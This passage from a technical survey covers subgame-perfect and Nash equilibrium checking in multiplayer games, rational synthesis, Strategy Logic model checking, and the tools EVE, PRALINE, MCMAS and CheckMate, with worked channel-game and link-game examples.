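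A partial method exists for discounted sums. The first n moves determine all payoffs up to a small error, so if no SPE violates the specification, a search to some finite depth will prove it. If an SPE violates the specification, the search may run forever.

### Passing because nobody can respond rationally

Some mean-payoff games have no SPE, and in those games the test succeeds vacuously for any specification. One example is the ending game from the earlier sections, in which two players take turns ending the game or passing, with an added Leader who controls nothing and always gets 0. Formally, every subgame-perfect response gives Leader more than 1, or more than any other threshold, because there are no subgame-perfect responses.

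Brice and colleagues call this the temptation of chaos, and it becomes a practical problem when a designer compares programs. Suppose Leader can either accept a contract that gives her a payoff of 1 or start the ending game between the other two players, which gives her 0. If the specification requires a payoff greater than 1, the program that accepts the contract fails and the program that starts the ending game passes.

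The same problem can arise in the product game. Suppose Leader's machine lets her either stop immediately with payoff 0 or start the ending game. If she stops, the other players have nothing to do, so their response is rational, and a specification that requires more than 0 should fail. But an SPE of the product game must include an equilibrium after each of Demon's choices, including the choice to start the ending game, which has no SPE. The product game therefore has no SPE either, and the specification passes. Brice and colleagues state their reduction without excluding this case. The reduction is exact for deterministic machines, and for machines with open choices if every subgame has an SPE, as with parity, energy and discounted-sum objectives. For mean-payoff objectives, the coNP bound therefore holds for an ordinary program, but a protocol with open choices needs a separate argument.

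One safeguard is to require that a rational response exists. Kupferman and Shenwald require this for Nash equilibria in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* because their games allow simultaneous moves. For example, if the two players who respond to Leader play matching pennies, there is no pure Nash response, so Leader's strategy fails. Kupferman and Shenwald add that even when a response exists, players who keep switching to their best reply may never reach it.

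This safeguard rejects every program that leads to the ending game, even if Leader would do well however the others behaved. Brice and colleagues instead test Leader against responses that are as rational as possible. They take the least ε for which an ε-SPE response exists and require every ε-SPE response for that ε to meet the specification. In the ending game, the least ε is 1 and Leader gets 0 in every 1-SPE, so she passes only if t is below 0. When exact responses exist, the least ε is 0 and the repaired test gives the same result as the original.

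This repair has two weaknesses. An ε-SPE lets every player forgo a gain of up to ε after any history, so if one remote part of a game forces ε up to 1, players elsewhere may also forgo gains of up to 1, even though they have exact best responses, and Leader may fail as a result. The result also depends on the units of each player's rewards, because changing them can change the least ε without changing anyone's preferences.

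It is also unavailable when preferences are not based on numbers. Bruyère and colleagues describe a single player who chooses once between a and b and prefers each to the other. The player therefore has no rational response, and there is no gain to compare with ε. Requiring that a rational response exist still works in this case.

### The cost of the repair

In mean-payoff games, the repaired test is complete for P^NP, which allows polynomially many successive NP queries. Brice shows that the least ε for which an ε-SPE exists is a fraction with only polynomially many digits. An NP algorithm can decide whether a game has an ε-SPE for a given ε. Binary search therefore finds the least ε with polynomially many queries, and one more query checks whether some ε-SPE for that value violates the specification.

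The hardness proof makes the least ε spell out the solution to a logical problem. Take a formula with variables x₁, …, xₙ and list its satisfying assignments in the order of the binary numbers they represent. Deciding whether xₙ is true in the first one is P^NP-complete. In Brice's game, a player called Adélaïde can enter a cycle in which the others spell out an assignment. Each true variable xᵢ costs her 1/2ⁱ, so she gets

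2 − (x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ).

She could get 2 by staying out once, because another player would then end the game. Entering the cycle is therefore irrational by exactly the amount in brackets.

For example, suppose the formula requires x₂ to be true and at least one of x₁ and x₃ to be true. The satisfying assignments are 011, 110 and 111, which correspond to ε = 3/8, 3/4 and 7/8. The least ε is 3/8, so the responses that are as rational as possible give the assignment 011. One more player, who controls nothing, gets 0 if the last variable, xₙ, is true and more than 0 otherwise, so testing that player's payoff shows whether xₙ is true.

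### Constructing a controller

If a program fails the test, its designer may want an algorithm to find one that passes. This problem is called rational synthesis and has two main forms. In cooperative synthesis, the designer chooses Leader's strategy and suggests strategies to the other players, who follow them unless they can gain by deviating. In non-cooperative synthesis, the designer chooses only Leader's strategy, which must meet the specification against every rational response.

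The channel game shows the difference between cooperative and non-cooperative solutions when the specification requires only that message 1 arrives. The program "send at s, jam at c" is a cooperative solution if the designer also suggests that process 2 wait, since process 2 gets 0 whether it waits or sends. It is not a non-cooperative solution, because process 2 could equally send and cause a permanent collision. The program "send at s, resolve at c" is a solution of both kinds.

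Kupferman and Shenwald also allow games in which only some players accept suggestions. They model a hostile component as a player whose objective is the opposite of Leader's. A model of the dam could therefore treat the weather as hostile and the other electricity producers as rational.

Cooperative synthesis for SPEs with parity objectives is NP-complete. In *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for SPEs and ω-Regular Objectives*, Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2025) translate the non-cooperative problem into a game between two Provers, who try to show that a good strategy for Leader exists, and a Challenger, who looks for a rational response that defeats it.

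1. Challenger announces which players will win and which will lose. Leader must be among the losers.
2. When it is Leader's turn in the original game, Prover 1 chooses the move.
3. When it is another player's turn, Challenger proposes a move. Prover 2 either accepts it or makes that player deviate.
4. After a deviation, Challenger announces new results, in which the player who deviated must not do better than in the previous announcement.

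If Prover 2 eventually stops deviating, Challenger wins when the latest announcement is correct. If only one player deviates infinitely often, Challenger wins when that player does no better than announced. Challenger also wins if two or more players deviate infinitely often, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player.

For example, suppose process 1 is Leader and always sends at s, so its only remaining decision is at c. Suppose also that the specification is again that both messages arrive. Challenger announces that process 2 will lose and proposes that it wait. If Prover 1's strategy is to resolve collisions, Prover 2 makes process 2 send instead. Challenger must again announce a loss for process 2, but the play goes to b, where process 2 wins, so the Provers win. If Prover 1's strategy is to jam, process 2 loses whether it waits or sends, and Challenger wins.

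Prover 1 sees the moves of the simulated play but not Challenger's announcements or proposals. Otherwise, the Provers could win the translated game even when Leader has no winning strategy. Suppose Leader loses whatever she does, but her only move decides whether another player wins. If Prover 1 knew which result Challenger had announced for that player, he could always make the announcement false and so win. Hiding the announcements forces him to choose Leader's strategy in advance, as a programmer must.

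Three-player games with hidden information are undecidable in general, but this one has enough structure to be solved. Bruyère and colleagues merge the two Provers into one, who sees only what Prover 1 saw. At each step, this Prover commits to a table that lists Prover 2's reply to every possible situation. They then remove the hidden information by tracking the set of situations the Prover considers possible, which produces an ordinary two-player parity game.

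| Number of players | Objective | Upper bound | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unrestricted | parity | 2EXPTIME | PSPACE-hard |
| fixed | parity | EXPTIME | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| fixed | reachability | polynomial time | |

The problem is hard mainly because of the number of players. With k players, there are up to 2ᵏ possible announcements, and tracking sets of situations adds another exponential. An earlier method, which translated the problem into Strategy Logic (a logic for statements about strategies), takes triply exponential time for goals in linear temporal logic, even with a fixed number of players.

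The known bounds for parity objectives are far apart. According to Brice, the Nash version is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME, and it is in PSPACE if the number of players is fixed. Synthesis against subgame-perfect responses could therefore still be no harder than synthesis against Nash responses.

When a solution exists, the algorithm also produces a strategy machine for Leader. With a fixed number of players, the machine has at most exponentially many memory states, and some games require that many. This helps explain why synthesis is so much harder than verification, because a designer who guesses a program and then verifies it may have to guess an exponentially large one.

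Synthesis can also make the temptation of chaos worse, because Leader can choose a strategy to which no rational response exists. She cannot do this in parity games, where each of her strategies has a subgame-perfect response. In mean-payoff games she can, even against one player, by using a strategy with infinite memory. Suppose the other player decides when to hand control to Leader. If the player does so after k steps, Leader repeats a pattern of k steps that give the player a payoff of 1 and one step that gives 0. The player then averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9, but gets 0 by waiting forever. There is no best response, because handing over control one step later always gives a higher average.

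Brice gives a strategy of this kind as an example for discounted sums, but it cannot work there. Discounted payoffs are continuous at infinity, so if the payoff kept rising as the player waited longer, waiting forever would be at least as good as leaving at any time.

In energy games, non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, because the verification question reduces to it. For mean-payoff objectives with several players responding, Brice lists decidability as open, even if Leader may use only finite memory. With that restriction, an algorithm can try machines one after another and verify each. It will find a controller if there is one, but otherwise it will never stop.

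## Temporal logic and software for checking equilibria

Each algorithm in the earlier sections solves one kind of problem for one kind of game. Logicians offer a more general method, in which the user writes the equilibrium condition as a formula and a model checker decides whether the formula is true of the system. This method covers SPEs as well as Nash equilibria, but the available software is more limited. The main programs for concurrent games look for Nash equilibria, and CheckMate, which tests subgame perfection, works on finite game trees.

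### Equilibria as formulas

LTL describes runs and cannot refer to strategies. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that process 1 has a strategy that delivers its message whatever process 2 does, but it cannot name a strategy in one condition and use it again in another. Expressing a Nash equilibrium requires this, because player 1's best response must be the same strategy that player 2 responds to.

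*Strategy logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2010) solved this problem by adding variables for strategies. Its logic covers two-player turn-based games, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to concurrent games with any number of players. The extended version adds to LTL the quantifiers "there is a strategy v" (∃v) and "for every strategy v" (∀v), and a binding that makes a given player use a given strategy.

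Let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be a profile, and let γᵢ be player i's goal, written in LTL. Write [u] γᵢ if γᵢ holds on the play that u produces, and [u₋ᵢ, v] γᵢ if it holds when player i switches to v. The Nash condition is then

NE(u) = for every player i, ∀v ([u₋ᵢ, v] γᵢ → [u] γᵢ).

In words, if player i could achieve the goal with some strategy v, player i already achieves it with uᵢ. Aminof, Malvone and colleagues (2016), in *Extended Graded Modalities in Strategy Logic*, express subgame perfection by adding one more layer:

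SPE(u) = ∀w₁ … ∀wₙ [w] G NE(u),

where G is the LTL operator "always". The formula ∃u SPE(u) is true exactly when the game has a profile that meets this condition.

### How the formula covers every history

The strategies w are used only to produce histories. For any history h, some profile w produces a play that begins with h. The operator G requires NE(u) to hold at every position of that play, including the end of h. Since w ranges over all profiles, NE(u) must hold after every history.

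At the end of h, the players switch from w to what remains of u after h. Mogavero and colleagues define these remaining strategies the same way the definition of an SPE does.

In the channel game, let m₁ be true at the states where message 1 has arrived, so process 1's goal is "eventually m₁". Let u be the profile in which process 1 sends and would jam at c, while process 2 waits. If both processes send at s under w, the play goes to c. There, process 1 misses its goal if it follows u but achieves it if it resolves, so NE(u) is false at c and SPE(u) is false.

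The original Strategy Logic cannot express subgame-perfect equilibria. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig explain in *Rational Synthesis* (2009) that its formulas always start the strategies from the initial state and so cannot refer to histories that diverge from those strategies. They solved this by adding variables that range over histories.

After a history h, the SPE formula evaluates each goal only on the rest of the play, which can cause errors when h has already settled a goal. Suppose a robot has to visit a charging station once and has already done so. By Selten's definition, it has won and may go anywhere. The formula still requires the robot to return to the station if it can, so it can reject a genuine SPE. Recording the visit in the state and making "visited" the goal fixes this. Parity objectives don't need this change.

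### The cost of model checking

The model-checking algorithms represent strategies as infinite labelled trees, as Ummels did, and build an automaton that accepts the trees satisfying the formula. Each switch between ∃ and ∀ can make the automaton exponentially larger. For the original logic, Chatterjee and colleagues give a running time of d + 1 nested exponentials in the length of a formula with d switches. Mogavero and colleagues prove that no algorithm for the extended logic can run within a fixed number of nested exponentials for all formulas. For any fixed formula, however, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

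Equilibrium formulas are among the easier ones to check. The existence of a Nash equilibrium has the form ∃u ∀v, with one switch from existential to universal quantifiers. The existence of an SPE has the form ∃u ∀w ∀v, which also has only one switch because the added quantifiers are universal, like the one that follows. Both questions are in 2EXPTIME.

Aminof and colleagues show that a model checker can also decide in 2EXPTIME whether an equilibrium is unique. They count two strategies as different if they prescribe different actions after even one history, so the channel game has many SPEs, including one in which both processes wait a round before sending. But both messages arrive in all of them. A designer usually needs only a shared property like this, which rational verification checks directly, and not the stricter condition of uniqueness.

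The 2EXPTIME bound is far higher than the bound for SPEs in parity games, where the problem is NP-complete. Much of the difference arises because translating an LTL goal into a deterministic parity automaton can produce an automaton doubly exponentially larger than the formula. A designer whose goals are already parity objectives is better off with the specialised algorithms.

In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) defend their original restriction to turn-based games. They argue that a concurrent game with deterministic strategies behaves like a turn-based one, because if a formula quantifies over player 1's strategy first, player 2's can be chosen with full knowledge of it, as if player 1 had moved first. They think simultaneous moves make most sense with randomised strategies, for which the existence of equilibria is undecidable. This is a fair criticism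 of using pure strategies for games like matching pennies, but the request-line game shows that simultaneous moves matter even when nobody randomises, because they can hide who deviated.

### Iterated Boolean games

*Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2014) studies a model without an explicit graph. In every round, the players simultaneously set the Boolean variables they control to true or false. Play continues forever, each player has an LTL goal, and the strategies are machines that read everyone's earlier choices. The description of such a game can be very compact. With 20 variables, there are over a million possible joint choices per round, but the description only has to list the variables, their owners and the goals.

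In one example, player 1 controls p and wants p and q to be true at the same time infinitely often. Player 2 controls q and wants them to be false at the same time infinitely often. If the players switch between true and false in step, both succeed. If player 1 always chooses true and player 2 always chooses false, both fail, but neither can succeed by changing strategy alone. This second profile is even an SPE, since the players behave the same way after every history and no finite beginning of a play affects whether the goals are met.

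To check whether a profile of machines is a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm translates each machine into an LTL formula of polynomial size, with extra variables for the memory states. The formula holds on exactly the runs in which the player follows the machine. For each player i who loses, the algorithm checks whether some run satisfies both i's goal and the formulas of all the other machines. Any such run is a profitable deviation. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability.

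Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a program can guarantee a specification φ in every environment. One player wants φ, another wants its negation, and two more play a version of matching pennies in which both win if φ holds. If φ fails, one of these two loses and can win by switching, so φ holds in every equilibrium. The player who wants the negation then cannot prevent φ by changing strategy, so the first player's strategy guarantees φ.

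Deciding whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies a given LTL property is only PSPACE-complete when every goal has the form "always ψ", where ψ concerns a single round. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the property is compatible with the goals of all players whom the others cannot punish. The proof allows punishers to sacrifice their own goals, so it does not apply to SPEs.

Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge also report a 2EXPTIME-completeness result for what they call consistent-subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires a Nash equilibrium only in the subgames that the profile reaches. This condition is weaker than SPE, although they present it as a refinement. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it, because a Nash equilibrium is optimal at every point of the play it produces. The jamming profile of the channel game would satisfy it too, since its play never reaches c. The result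 therefore gives no information about non-credible threats.

One of their examples also shows how win-or-lose goals can allow an implausible threat to support a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In an auction, the bidder with the lower price limit gets the item for £0 by threatening to bid forever if the other bids at all. Nobody would expect a real bidder to do this, but in the model a bidder who pays too much and a bidder who gets nothing both miss their goal. Once the price has passed the bidder's limit, carrying out the threat leaves the bidder no worse off than stopping, so subgame perfection does not rule it out. The model would need a payoff that distinguishes overpaying from losing to do that.

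### Checking full subgame perfection with LTL

*Iterated Boolean Games* does not cover the check for full SPEs, but its translation of machines into LTL makes one possible. For each player i, we write a formula about a compliant run A and a deviating run B, as in the deviation game, with a new variable d that marks the moment when they may separate:

1. The variable d becomes true at some point and stays true. Until then, the two runs are identical, and the players may do anything.
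2. In both runs, every machine updates its memory correctly at all times.
3. Once d is true, all players follow their machines in run A, and all except i follow them in run B.
4. Player i's goal holds on run B and fails on run A.

Some pair of runs satisfies this formula exactly when player i has a profitable deviation after some history. The profile is an SPE if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable for every player. In the channel game, with similar formulas added for the transition table, the jamming profile is not an SPE because the two runs can share the history s, c and then continue with jam in run A and resolve in run B.

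The formula has polynomial size, so the check is in PSPACE, and it is also PSPACE-hard. The hardness proof for the Nash check applies here too, because it uses a one-player game in which the player either has a profitable deviation from the start or cannot achieve the goal after any history. In terms of complexity classes, checking an SPE in these games is therefore no harder than checking a Nash equilibrium. A designer who already has strategy machines could run the check with an ordinary LTL satisfiability solver.

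### EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE) is a program for designers who don't have a strategy profile yet. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes how EVE decides whether a system has a Nash equilibrium and whether an LTL property holds in some or all of its equilibria. EVE can also construct the equilibrium strategies.

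The user describes each component as a module in the Simple Reactive Modules Language. A module controls some variables and has a list of commands, each with a condition and an action. For example, one command may allow a server that is answering clients to continue, while another with the same condition allows it to start exchanging updates with other servers. The module's strategy chooses between them. The user adds an LTL goal for each module and the property to check. EVE then works in three steps:

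1. It converts the LTL goals into parity automata and combines them with the system, which gives a concurrent game with parity objectives.
2. For each player j, it solves a parity game to find the states from which all the others together can make j lose.
3. It tries each possible set of winners. For each set, it keeps only the states from which the others can punish every loser, then looks for a play on which all the chosen winners succeed.

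This method finds Nash equilibria but not SPEs, because the punishers in step 2 ignore their own goals. In the channel game, it would allow process 1's threat to jam and so report that not every equilibrium delivers both messages. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues suggest that a similar method might work for refinements of Nash equilibrium, but EVE does not implement one.

They compare EVE with PRALINE and MCMAS, two other programs that they use to find Nash equilibria. Each has its own input language, so they first translated the models. PRALINE does not accept LTL goals, and its running times include the time taken to convert them. Neither program can directly test a property of the equilibria, so they turned each test into a question of whether an equilibrium exists by adding two players who play matching pennies unless the property holds.

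The table gives the time in seconds to decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours.

| Protocol | Players | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gossip | 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Gossip | 5 | 2.30 | 10.06 | over limit |
| Gossip | 7 | 203 | 5,156 | over limit |
| Gossip | 8 | 4,697 | over limit | over limit |
| Voting | 5 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,729 |
| Voting | 7 | 33 | 2,160 | over limit |
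| Voting | 8 | 167 | over limit | over limit |

MCMAS is fastest on the smallest games, and EVE does best on the larger ones. EVE still slows down quickly as games grow. In the gossip protocol, going from seven to eight players multiplies its running time by 23, although the larger game has only 256 states. Testing a property takes even longer, and EVE reaches the time limit with seven players.

The programs can also give different answers about whether an equilibrium exists. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues built a family of three-player games in which EVE finds an equilibrium while PRALINE and MCMAS find none. EVE's strategies can respond to the actions that players took, whereas those in the other two programs depend only on states. Punishment may therefore be possible only in EVE's model, as with the controller in the request-line game. MCMAS also uses strategies with imperfect recall,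 and in another family of games it misses an equilibrium that both other programs find. A designer should check what the real components can observe and remember before relying on any of these answers.

### What the protocol studies show

In the gossip protocol, servers called replica managers keep copies of the same data. Each can serve clients or switch to gossip mode. When two or more are in gossip mode, they exchange updates and then return to serving. Each manager's goal is to be in gossip mode infinitely often. EVE confirmed that no Nash equilibrium has all managers gossiping forever, and that in every Nash equilibrium at least one manager serves clients infinitely often. Both facts hold on every run of the model, whether or not the managers act rationally, because managers who gossip together must return to serving, so an ordinary model checker could have established them without game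 theory.

The voting protocol adapts Gifford's method for keeping replicated data consistent. The players take turns requesting access, and the others vote on each request. A player whose request fails gives way to the next in the queue, and the last request always succeeds. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues report that in every Nash equilibrium, each player's requests succeed infinitely often.

This is hard to reconcile with their description of the game. Suppose there are three players and all of them always vote no. Nobody votes on their own request, so no player can get access by changing only their own strategy. These strategies appear to form a Nash equilibrium in which only the last player is ever served. They would also form an SPE, because the players vote no after every history. The implementation may contain a rule that the description omits.

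Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues chose these examples to measure EVE's performance. The examples are useful for that, but they are weak evidence that equilibrium analysis finds protocol faults that other methods miss.

### CheckMate and blockchain protocols

Subgame perfection is easier to automate in finite game trees, where backward induction applies. *Reasoning about Games via a First-order Modal Model Checking Approach* (2014) gives logical formulas for Nash equilibrium and SPE in such games and proves that the formulas match the definitions.

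CheckMate is a program that applies game theory to blockchain protocols. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes how it tests whether a protocol tolerates arbitrary misbehaviour and gives its users a reason to follow it. The analysis involves three main properties:

- Weak immunity: players who follow the protocol do not suffer a loss, whatever the others do.
- Collusion resilience: no group of players gains by deviating together.
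- Practicality: the intended behaviour remains rational at each later decision, which is where subgame perfection comes in.

Off-chain protocols let users pay one another directly and record only the results on the blockchain. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (2021) explicitly uses subgame-perfect equilibria to analyze them. It determines whether practicality holds in a game between two users, A and B, by computing all the game's subgame-perfect equilibria.

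Part of that proof concerns a profile in which A plays H instead of the cheating move D, and B plans to answer D with P. The profile is a Nash equilibrium because A gets 0 whatever she does. Practicality also depends on what B would do after D. When d_A < f, a different reply is subgame perfect, so an equilibrium that relied on P would contain a non-credible threat that a Nash test would not detect.

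CheckMate works in real arithmetic so that it can handle conditions like d_A < f. In the tree from the section on backward induction, suppose we replace player 1's payoff of 0 for retaliating with r. If r is below 1, player 1 would settle if challenged, so player 2 would challenge, and player 1 therefore stops at the start. If r is above 1, player 1 would retaliate, so player 2 would accept, and player 1 therefore continues. A solver for real arithmetic can prove each claim for all such r at once, which testing individual values cannot do.

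*Scaling CheckMate* reports that the program decided the security of 15 benchmarks. Five come from real-world protocols, and others are board games and textbook examples from game theory. These benchmarks are closer to deployed systems than EVE's two case studies, but the games are much simpler than the general concurrent model.

| Program | Games | Strategies | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
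| EVE | simultaneous moves, infinite plays | depend on states and actions | Nash |
| PRALINE | simultaneous moves, infinite plays | depend on states only | Nash |
| MCMAS | simultaneous moves, infinite plays | imperfect recall | Nash, in these experiments |
| CheckMate | finite trees, one player moves at a time | one move at each decision point | SPE, as part of practicality |

PRISM-games, a program for games that include chance, belongs with the probabilistic methods in the next section.

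A designer who applies a method for finite trees to a protocol with no fixed end has to cut the protocol off after some number of rounds, which can change the equilibria. If the channel game stops after one round, the processes cannot recover from a collision. When process 1 sends, process 2 then gets 0 whether it sends or waits, so there is an SPE in which only message 1 arrives. With two or more rounds, both messages arrive in every SPE, as in the infinite game, so a check of the one-round version would report a failure that the infinite game does not have. Even the two-round version is not a tree in which one player moves at a time, because both processes choose at s without seeing each other's action.

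## From deterministic to probabilistic and correlated equilibria

So far, the games and the players' strategies have been deterministic. In real systems, a network may drop a message whatever the processes do, and a process may pick its action at random. A strategy profile then determines a probability for each play rather than a single play, and a player's payoff is the average over all plays, weighted by these probabilities. Much of the deterministic check carries over, but finding a player's best deviation becomes much harder.

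### Two links with random delivery

Suppose two processes each have one message to send and simultaneously choose between a fast link and a slow link. Which messages arrive is then random.

| Process 1 | Process 2 | Probability that message 1 arrives | Probability that message 2 arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slow | slow | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| fast | slow | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| slow | fast | 0.25 | 0.75 |
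| fast | fast | 0 | 0 |

This game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one process uses the fast link and the other uses the slow one. It also has an equilibrium in which each process independently picks the slow link with probability 2/3. Against this strategy, the slow link delivers with probability 2/3 × 0.625 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the fast link with probability 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. In any equilibrium, the actions a player randomises between must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse one. An algorithm can therefore test a randomised strategy against single actions only.

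Randomisation also guarantees an SPE in every game with a fixed last round. In that round, each state is a one-shot game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. We can replace the round by the equilibrium payoffs and work backwards. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that this makes the existence problem trivial, so in their 2025 paper on probabilistic games (journal version May 2026) they concentrate on checking a given profile.

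### A game with a clock

Earlier work on probabilistic systems in formal verification mostly asked whether a property holds with probability 1 on infinite runs. According to Rajasekaran and Vardi, the techniques for deterministic systems can answer such questions. They ask instead for exact expected payoffs, under these assumptions:

- The game ends once the play has visited F states. The input gives F in binary, so a deadline of a million takes only 20 digits.
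- Every player has a reachability goal, so a player's payoff is the probability of visiting the goal before the deadline.
- At most b players choose at any one state, for a fixed number b.
- Every probability in the game and the strategies has exactly L binary digits.
- Each player has a separate strategy machine. It updates its memory deterministically but outputs a probability for each action.

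The fixed precision excludes some equilibria, such as the one in the link game, because the probability 2/3 has no finite binary expansion. If process 2 used the slow link with probability 683/1,024 instead, process 1 would do slightly better by always using the fast link, and an exact check would reject the profile. Rajasekaran and Vardi defend the restriction by arguing that real programs also have finite precision, but a designer would probably want to allow a small gain ε in such cases.

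### Replacing the path with a Markov chain

In the deterministic check, a combined state records the game state and the memory state of every machine. Here it must also record the number of moves left. When everyone follows their machines, the combined states form a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities for the next one.

Let x be a game state together with the machines' memory states, and let P(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y. To compute it, we multiply the probabilities of the players' actions by the game's own transition probability, then add up the results over all joint choices. The probability pᵢ(x, t) that player i's goal occurs now or within t more moves is

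- 1 if x is already at the goal;
- 0 if x is not at the goal and t = 0;
- the sum over y of P(x, y) · pᵢ(y, t − 1) otherwise.

For example, suppose resolving a collision in the channel game works half the time, and the game otherwise stays at c. Suppose also that both processes always send at s and process 1 always resolves at c. With t moves left at c, both messages arrive with probability 1 − 1/2ᵗ, which is 0.875 for t = 3 but 0.5 for t = 1. The same game state therefore has different values at different times.

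Because the game must end, the one-shot deviation principle holds, so if a profile is not an SPE, some player can gain by changing one action at some reachable combined state. For a game that visits four states, the tests at the states along the prescribed play are as follows.

| State | Moves left | Payoff from complying | Changed action | Payoff after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
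| s | 3 | 0.75 | one process waits once | 0 for that process |
| c | 2 | 0.75 | process 1 jams once | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | process 1 jams once | 0 |

The processes can also reach s with two moves or one move left, by waiting together. Sending is at least as good as waiting in these cases too, so the profile is an SPE. As in the deterministic check, we leave out histories in which the player has already won.

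### Comparing huge numbers in little memory

The difficulty is the size of the numbers. If the deadline is a million moves and every probability has ten binary digits, the probability of one play in a turn-based game can have about 20 million digits. The number of combined states is also exponential in the number of machines. An algorithm with polynomial memory cannot store even one such probability, let alone a table of them.

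Rajasekaran and Vardi treat the probabilities as the solution of an exponentially large system of equations. They bound the number of digits in the solution and use results about circuits to show that polynomial memory is enough. We can see why this is plausible by looking at how probabilities combine over longer and longer stretches of play. Write Pₜ(x, y) for the probability of going from x to y in exactly t moves. Then

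P₂ₜ(x, z) = sum over y of Pₜ(x, y) · Pₜ(y, z).

Each use of the formula doubles the number of moves covered, so 20 uses cover more than a million. The sum has exponentially many terms, but no term depends on another, so a very wide circuit with only polynomially many layers could compute them all at once. An algorithm can evaluate such a circuit in polynomial memory by recomputing each digit when needed instead of storing it.

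To find a fault in a profile, the algorithm guesses a combined state, a player and a changed action, checks that the state is reachable, and compares two probabilities digit by digit. Checking whether a profile is an SPE is therefore in PSPACE. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that this remains true if all players can choose at every state.

### Why the weaker condition is harder to check

For Nash equilibria, they prove that the checking problem is EXPTIME-complete, even in turn-based games. Every SPE is a Nash equilibrium, so the stricter condition is apparently the easier one to check. (Nobody has proved that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, but most researchers believe they do.)

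Checking the Nash condition requires finding the most a player could gain from any deviation, measured from the start of the game. Testing single moves is not enough, because testing them after every history would wrongly reject the jamming profile of the channel game, and testing them only along the prescribed play can miss a profitable deviation that needs several changes.

With the other machines fixed, the deviating player faces a Markov decision process, a one-player game that includes chance. The best payoff from a combined state x is

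Vᵢ(x, t) = max over actions a of the sum over y of P(x, a, y) · Vᵢ(y, t − 1),

where P(x, a, y) is the probability of moving from x to y if player i takes action a. The boundary values at t = 0 and at the goal are the same as before.

In a deterministic game, a deviation produces a single path, which an algorithm can guess one move at a time. In a game with random outcomes, a deviation must include a response to every possible outcome. There may be exponentially many outcomes, so the algorithm cannot guess the whole deviation and store it in polynomial memory.

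Doubling also fails, because an action that makes one halfway state more likely may make another less likely, and which is better depends on what the player can do afterwards. Rajasekaran and Vardi describe parts of the Nash check as inherently sequential. A straightforward algorithm works backwards through all the combined states and takes exponential time, as does computing an SPE from scratch by backward induction.

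| Separate strategy machines | Best deviation from the start | One changed action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic game | search for one path, in polynomial memory | compare two paths, in polynomial memory |
| Random game with a deadline | solve a Markov decision process, EXPTIME-complete | compare two probabilities, in polynomial memory |

Although SPEs are easier to check than Nash equilibria, they are not easier to achieve, because every SPE is also a Nash equilibrium. A designer can therefore run the SPE check first, and needs the harder Nash check only if the profile fails and the designer would still accept an equilibrium with non-credible threats.

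If the input lists every combined state and writes the deadline in unary, the chain is only polynomially large and both problems fall into lower complexity classes, though a gap between them remains. The Nash check becomes P-complete, because it amounts to solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The SPE check needs only memory proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input size.

### Recommendations from a shared signal

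Players who randomise independently cannot coordinate their choices. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed letting them act on a shared random signal. A mediator draws a joint choice m from a probability distribution σ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player their own action in m. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. That is, for every player i, every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′,

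sum over all m with mᵢ = a of σ(m) · (uᵢ(m) − uᵢ(m[i → a′])) ≥ 0,

where uᵢ(m) is player i's payoff from m, and m[i → a′] replaces player i's action by a′. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of one another.

In the link game, suppose the mediator recommends the slow link to both processes with probability 1/2, and each of the two splits (fast for one process and slow for the other) with probability 1/4. A process told to use the fast link knows that the other will use the slow one, so it gets 0.75 by obeying and 0.625 by disobeying. A process told to use the slow link knows that the other will use the slow one with probability 2/3, so it gets 0.5 whether it obeys or not. Both processes are therefore willing to obey.

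| Equilibrium of the link game | Process 1 | Process 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process 1 fast, process 2 slow | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Process 1 slow, process 2 fast | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Independent choices, slow with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correlated, highest total | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| Correlated, lowest total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The signal lets the processes do better than in any Nash equilibrium while getting equal payoffs. It can also make both worse off, as in the last row, where the mediator recommends fast to both processes with probability 0.2 and to each one alone with probability 0.4.

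The recommendations must be private, because if the mediator announced the whole joint choice, both processes would know when both were supposed to use the slow link, and each would switch to the fast one. A public coin toss can only alternate between Nash equilibria, so the total would stay at 1.

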